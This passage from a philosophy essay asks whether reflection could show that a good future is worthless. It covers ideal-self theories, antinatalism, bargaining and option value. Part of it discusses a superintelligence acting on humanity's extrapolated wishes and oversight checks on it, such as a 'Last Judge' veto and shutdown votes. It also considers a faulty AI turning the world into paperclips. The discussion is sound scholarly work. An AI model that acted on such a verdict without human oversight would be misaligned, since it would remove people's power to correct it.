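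Choosing between procedures therefore already requires values. An adviser who dismissed common-sense utopia would be in the same position as galaxy Joe, and the utopia's inhabitants could reasonably ask whether her verdict came from their values or from the procedure. They should also ask whether she meant that their utopia was worse than nothing or only worse than some alternative. Galaxy Joe thinks the puppies are far worse than the mirrors, but he doesn't say that they are worse than nothing.

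Carlsmith allows that different procedures might mostly agree. He thinks few of his possible ideal selves, for example, would want to spend their lives eating bricks. If nearly all of a person's ideal selves thought a happy future worthless, she would have a serious reason to reconsider, but Carlsmith holds that she could still refuse to follow them. A friend of his worried that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self. On this view people partly create their values by choosing, which Carlsmith compares to existentialism. A drawback is that a cruel man would be equally free to reject an ideal self who had learned to be kind.

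There is a good argument that someone whose values are still vague is safer following the ideal selves anyway. If those selves agree with one another, that person learns what they really value, and if they don't, no answer is better than another, so the person loses nothing. But someone who already cares deeply about people being happy could lose that concern to a somewhat arbitrary procedure.

### Too many ideal selves

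A person's ideal selves can disagree even about whether there should be a future. Greenie, a hypothetical person, wants health, happiness, good relationships and, above all, to protect the environment. With full information and consistent desires, she might become a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investor in green technology. She might also become an eco-terrorist, or the leader of a euphoric death cult that opposes having children. An objectivist can exclude the last two by appealing to reasons not to harm people that apply whatever Greenie wants, but a subjectivist can't. One of Greenie's ideal selves may therefore welcome common-sense utopia while another wishes nobody would ever be born into it.

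The subjectivist could give priority to the ideal self most like the actual Greenie. But we idealise because her present desires may be confused, so it is hard to see why closeness to them should decide which self takes priority. The subjectivist could instead let the ideal selves vote, for example by Borda count, where each self ranks the options and, with five options, gives four points to the first, three to the second, and so on. The extreme selves would probably lose. But the selves might support the winning option for incompatible reasons, and the actual Greenie might feel no inclination to follow the result. The outcome also depends on which selves vote. If most of Greenie's possible lives would drive her insane, a random selection of her ideal selves would be mostly insane.

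Another proposal, the trusteeship solution, is that the actual Greenie chooses one of her ideal selves and should do what that self would want. She is like someone appointing a trustee, who then acts on his own judgement of her interests. It may seem odd to leave this choice to the worst-informed person involved. Defenders reply that every candidate is consistent and fully informed, so her ignorance can't lead her to a bad one.

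On this proposal, the cult leader's verdict against the future has authority over Greenie only if she would choose the cult leader. Most people presumably wouldn't choose such a self, though Metzinger could object that existence bias would determine their choice. If Greenie did choose the cult leader, she would have a reason to prefer a world without people, but her neighbours would not.

Nobody can inspect all of their ideal selves, so the proposal depends on what Greenie *would* choose if she could, and it solves the problem only if there is a definite answer. Carlsmith suspects that such choices may depend on the weather or on what someone had for breakfast. If so, Greenie might pick the marine biologist on one morning and the cult leader on another, and she could not use the theory to decide which choice to trust.

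## A collective verdict against the future, and whether to override it

A person who distrusts her ideal selves can ignore them with little effect on anyone else, but more is at stake if a machine acts on everybody's ideal selves at once. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed giving this task to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. It would do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. Suppose it found that humanity would then want there to be no future, not even a good one.

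### What everyone would agree in wanting

The machine would have to do more than supply missing facts. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve and says this will protect other people, but his real motive is hatred. If Fred would be horrified at the idea once his hatred faded, killing Steve is not part of his extrapolated volition.

The machine would act only where people's improved wishes agree. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, nearly everyone would want to stop an AI from turning them into paperclips, but they might never agree about pizza toppings. The machine should stop that AI but take no action on toppings. It would consider how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so 10% with a firm wish can cancel out 60% with a mild and confused one.

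A bare majority against the future would therefore not be enough. If a sizeable minority firmly wanted descendants, humanity would have no agreed wish, and people would go on having children. Arbital suggests that a small group who care intensely about animals could still protect them, since few others would gain much from hurting them. Opponents of new lives couldn't count on so little resistance, because many people care intensely about having descendants.

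In 2004 Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and to act cautiously on wishes that people today couldn't understand. If our distant future selves attached huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that might justify protecting the cheesecakes we have, but not filling our lives with them. A verdict against the future could count as preventing births, and so need less agreement. But Yudkowsky's rules also require more agreement the larger the share of possible futures the machine rules out, and this verdict would rule out every future with people in it. He soon doubted whether to build these rules in from the start, because they might make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct.

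Only people now alive would count toward the verdict. Arbital defends this as the simplest boundary, and adds that the machine can consider others if the living would want it to. A reader replies that one could just as well start by counting the people who would exist in later generations. Counting them seems an obvious way to protect the inhabitants of common-sense utopia, who otherwise have no say in whether they will exist. Fehige would answer that their wish to live needs satisfying only if somebody creates them.

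### Who may say no

Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", an ordinary person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers 1 for proceed or 0 for stop. He would allow people to switch the machine off but not to steer it. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else about what the judge saw. Otherwise they might be tempted to adjust the machine until it gave an answer they liked.

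Arbital describes another check, an up-or-down vote based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. The vote would decide only whether the result for humanity is too horrible to allow. If the result is voted down, the machine works out humanity's wishes again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had the power to. If a second vote rejects the new result too, the machine shuts down.

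This procedure is meant to stop a selfish majority, such as one willing to keep artificial people as slaves. It would do much less against a sincere verdict that there should be no future. The contributors' votes come from idealised versions of them, who have learned and thought as much as everyone else's, so if ideal reflection turned people against the future, it would probably turn the contributors against it too. Leaving out the selfish parts wouldn't help, because someone whose concern for future people leads them to oppose creating them isn't being selfish. The Last Judge still has ordinary convictions and would be much more likely to refuse the verdict.

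Arbital uses the ancient Greeks to show the risks of using a veto and of forgoing one. If they had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, they might have filled the future with glorious deaths in battle. Suppose they instead ask it what they would want if they were wiser, look at the answer, and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in it. If they veto the result, they may prevent later generations from outgrowing ancient Greek values. But if they refuse on principle to look and the machine has a fault, it may turn their world into paperclips.

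Yudkowsky thinks something about even the best future is guaranteed to horrify us, just as something about the year 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800. Even most abolitionists, he says, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If even a good outcome would horrify us, our horror is only weak evidence that the machine has gone wrong.

Still, a Greek who saw our world could ask its people why they had lost interest in dying gloriously, whereas an empty world would have nobody to explain why it was an improvement. According to Arbital, if the machine could find no shared wish to avoid death by paperclips, its makers should conclude that they had chosen a silly way of extrapolating wishes. The judge would have similar reason to suspect a report that humanity wants no future, though the report could still be correct. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that such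 a judge doesn't make it any less urgent to decide what the AI should aim at.

Yudkowsky writes that the result "has no moral authority", and that he would decline to help with certain things even if all of humanity coherently wanted them. This fits the theory of ethics behind the proposal, in which what a person means by "right" depends on their own extrapolated volition, not humanity's. He could therefore consistently refuse to help humanity end itself. But if his own idealised self also wanted an empty world, he couldn't call that wish mistaken without giving up the theory.

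### When a conclusion counts against its premises

Some philosophers treat a verdict against the good future as a sign that something has gone wrong. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?*, Richard Yetter Chappell thinks utopia is clearly better than an empty void, and that recognising this should be "table stakes" for a moral theory. The Center's *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"* discusses an earlier article in which he argued against the procreation asymmetry from the premise that it is good for "awesome lives" to come into existence, meaning lives of very high quality by whatever standards matter.

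This way of arguing resembles G. E. Moore's reply to sceptics about the external world. Moore was more certain that he had hands than he was of any premise in the sceptic's argument, so he concluded that one of the premises was false. Anyone may reason like this about a valid argument, but only if they doubt its premises enough. Mogensen's argument about tortured lives, for example, has five premises. Suppose you are 99% sure that its conclusion is false. The chance that all five premises are true can then be at most 1%, so your doubts about them must add up to at least 99 percentage points, an average of about 20 each. If you are 95% sure of each premise, the chance that all five are true is at least 75%, so you can't also be 99% sure that the conclusion is false.

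Chappell's reply is therefore reasonable for people who, on reflection, doubt the premises that much, though it leaves open which premise is false. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that rival theories have conclusions that are harder to believe. On total utilitarianism, for example, it could be an improvement to create people whose lives are as hellish as possible if this raised a large enough population from almost perfect bliss to perfect bliss. If one incredible implication were enough to refute a theory, this one would refute total utilitarianism, and Arrhenius's theorems suggest that no theory would survive. People therefore have to compare how incredible each theory's implications are.

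The Center also denies that its allies value emptiness. Someone who believes that there is no positive value cares about the absence of suffering, and would rank a utopia without suffering among the best possible worlds. This answers the charge of "valorizing" the void, but not Chappell's main complaint, because such a person is still indifferent between that utopia and an empty world.

### Could anyone discover that the future is worthless?

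The main worry about Chappell's approach is that it could make moral discovery impossible. If the good future really were worthless, and people counted every argument for this as refuted by its conclusion, they would never find out. Carlsmith discusses a similar objection, that making principles fit the intuitions you already have can't correct those intuitions if they are wrong. He adds that anti-realists, who deny that there are moral facts independent of what people think, must first explain what "wrong" means here. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss debunking arguments, like Metzinger's, against some of the values evolution gave us. Yudkowsky expects our descendants to regard some ordinary practice of ours as we regard slavery, and mentions sending children to school as a possible example.

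But only complete certainty would rule out discovery. Someone who is 99% sure that the good future is worth having would drop to just under 50% after seeing two independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if that belief is false as if it is true. Someone with a strong conviction can fairly ask for strong evidence before giving it up, as long as some evidence would be enough.

The comparison with slavery also leaves out how people came to see that slavery was wrong. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that much moral progress happened because mistreated groups spoke up for themselves. They warn that chickens can't do this, nor can digital minds designed never to complain, so a lack of complaints doesn't prove that all is well. But the inhabitants of common-sense utopia can speak for themselves, and they would presumably say they were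 glad to be alive. Anyone arguing against their existence would therefore lack the kind of testimony that helped to discredit slavery.

Piller (2022), in *Benatar's Anti-Natalism*, asks whether attitudes people hold before doing any philosophy may limit the debate itself. He feels uneasy when antinatalists discuss how best to end all life, and would be embarrassed if his parents or children found out he had been present. Some philosophers would set a stricter limit. Elizabeth Anscombe refused to argue with anyone who thought it might be right to have an innocent person executed, because such a person "shows a corrupt mind". Sami Pihlström thinks Benatar's position is too far from any humanly possible morality even to be worth disagreeing with.

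Piller disagrees with Pihlström, because a rule that protected every deep conviction would put an end to much of philosophy. Benatar argues that intuitions deserve no special protection and that well-known biases have shaped the ones people use against him. Piller's position lies between the two: philosophers may argue for any conclusion they like, but people's ordinary attitudes can be a legitimate obstacle to acting on it. He imagines an admirer of Zeno, who argued that motion is impossible, using that argument to excuse missing meetings. His colleagues may laugh at the excuse even if they can't find the mistake in the argument. Similarly, Piller is happy to discuss whether existence is a harm, but he disapproves of planning to bring life to an end.

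The example is rather easy, since Zeno's admirer can observe motion just by walking. No equally plain observation shows that life is good. Firm attitudes can also block good changes, as when the Greeks veto a future without glorious deaths. Piller accepts that his objection has force only for people who share his admiration for life, and that others may find it dogmatic. David DeGrazia disagrees with Benatar but praised his honesty and courage.

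Piller's distinction is more useful when applied to Yudkowsky's machine, which would otherwise act on its conclusion as soon as it reached one. A Last Judge could stop the machine from acting without declaring the conclusion false. Philosophers could then keep studying the conclusion, as they still study Zeno's paradoxes.

### Whether humanity would reach a common verdict

A verdict from humanity also requires that people's reflections lead them to roughly the same conclusion. The Forethought essay argues against expecting this, even among people with superintelligent advisers. People's present agreement about goods such as health and money may not survive better technology, and some agreement results only from pressure. For example, the Mormon Church practised polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage,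 and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say that if moral realism is true, people would be more likely to reach the same beliefs, but the correct view would probably strike most of them as strange or even alien. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong automatically gives a person some motive to avoid it. If those philosophers are right, people may prefer not to learn the truth. If they are wrong, people may learn it and do nothing, as many do who believe they ought to give more to charity. So even if a realist were right that the good future is worthless, and everyone knew it, people might carry on having children.

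If anti-realism is true, the gap between what people morally ought to do and what they want is smaller, but there is less reason to expect them to agree. Two people who both become classical utilitarians might still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They might also disagree about how to reflect, such as how much weight to give simple principles. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these open choices "free parameters", and see no reason why people with different starting points should settle them all the same way.

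This argument is strongest against agreement on the *best* future, because small differences about what is valuable can lead to very different ideals. People need to share far fewer views about value to agree on whether a future is better than nothing. The two utilitarians could disagree about the best kind of experience and still agree that common-sense utopia is well worth having. But some free parameters matter even for this cruder judgement, above all how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering and whether a new happy life adds any value. If people settle these differently without making a mistake, there may be no collective verdict to obey or override.

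### A deal between optimists and pessimists

People who can't agree may still trade. In one of the Forethought essay's examples, people who want common-sense utopia take the Milky Way, while total utilitarians fill every other galaxy within reach with as much welfare as possible. Both groups get nearly everything they hoped for. Pessimists could offer the first group a similar deal, in which the Milky Way is full of happy people and the other galaxies stay empty. Someone who thinks every new life is a harm would still regret this, but would much prefer one inhabited galaxy to 20 billion.

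Pessimists would find it harder to reach a deal with total utilitarians, because both sides care about each extra galaxy and want opposite things done with it. The two sides might do better by agreeing on what the new lives should be like. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could create beings with plenty of both. Similarly, lives of great happiness with almost no suffering might give total utilitarians most of what they want while removing most of what pessimists fear.

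Bargaining also makes threats possible. In the essay's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. People who care most about suffering are especially easy to threaten. If people carry out even a small number of such threats, the future could lose most of its value, and on some views it would be worse than nothing.

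Thomas Cederborg noticed a related problem, described on Arbital, in a proposed bargaining method that makes a random person dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1% of people would use that power to create a hell for everybody else, 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth +1, the expected value of failed talks is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. An empty world is worth 0, so everyone else would be better off accepting it than letting the talks fail, and the 1% could demand almost anything. Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason to reject the random dictator as a starting point.

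### Keeping the choice open

People who are unsure about the verdict have a reason to wait. A surviving society can think further and decide later to have no more children, but nobody can reverse extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, discuss a version of this argument about settling space. Later generations may have better values than we do, know more about what settling space would be like, and be more willing to act on moral grounds. If they conclude that settling space would be bad, they can stay on Earth. This "option value" gives people with almost any moral view some reason to prevent extinction.

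A rough calculation shows how strong the argument for waiting can be. Suppose that common-sense utopia would last a million years, and that each century of it is worth +1 if happy lives add value and −1 if the verdict that the future would be harmful is correct. Suppose also that after one more century of reflection people would know the answer and act on it. Waiting loses 1 unit if the verdict is correct, while immediate extinction loses 10,000 units if it is false. By expected value, people should wait unless they are more than 99.99% sure of the verdict. If the future would be worthless rather than harmful, waiting loses nothing.

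The result changes if people would carry on regardless of what they discovered. Waiting would then risk 10,000 units of harm for the chance of 10,000 units of good, so it would be worthwhile only if the verdict was less than 50% likely. The calculation also assumes that a happy century could make up for a harmful one. Anyone who thinks that nothing can make up for some kinds of suffering will reject that assumption, and will point out that nobody can reverse a life of agony either.

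Option value helps least in the futures that pessimists fear most. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most future harm to come from societies controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would be unlikely to stop for moral reasons. In a model where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, they estimate the option value at only 0.07. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* asks why a society would be so terrible if its members could reflect carefully and act together. It quotes Gloor's complaint that relying on later generations ensures people follow a suffering-focused morality "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed".

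Common-sense utopia is close to that one instance, since its people are free, peaceful and well informed. The objection therefore gives little reason to think they couldn't reconsider. It matters more to people today, who can't choose between this utopia and extinction. Their survival leaves open both a good future and a terrible one.

Even in common-sense utopia, the verdict might be hard to act on. The inhabitants may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they would be arguing about whether having a child harms the child. A few dissenters could keep humanity going. If people had already settled distant stars, they might be too far apart to make a joint decision. If everyone did stop having children, another civilisation might take humanity's place. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect its values to be further from ours, which gives even a pessimist about humanity some reason to prefer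 that humans survive.

Waiting may also change who decides. One reader of the essay on option value trusts his own future judgement more than humanity's, and isn't reassured by the idea of paperclip-making machines reflecting on whether to make the paperclips green or blue. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that values can spread because the people who hold them have more children. Anyone who comes to believe that nobody should have children will probably leave no descendants. After many generations, the people reconsidering the verdict would mostly descend from people who had rejected it, and they may have inherited some of their ancestors' attachment to life.
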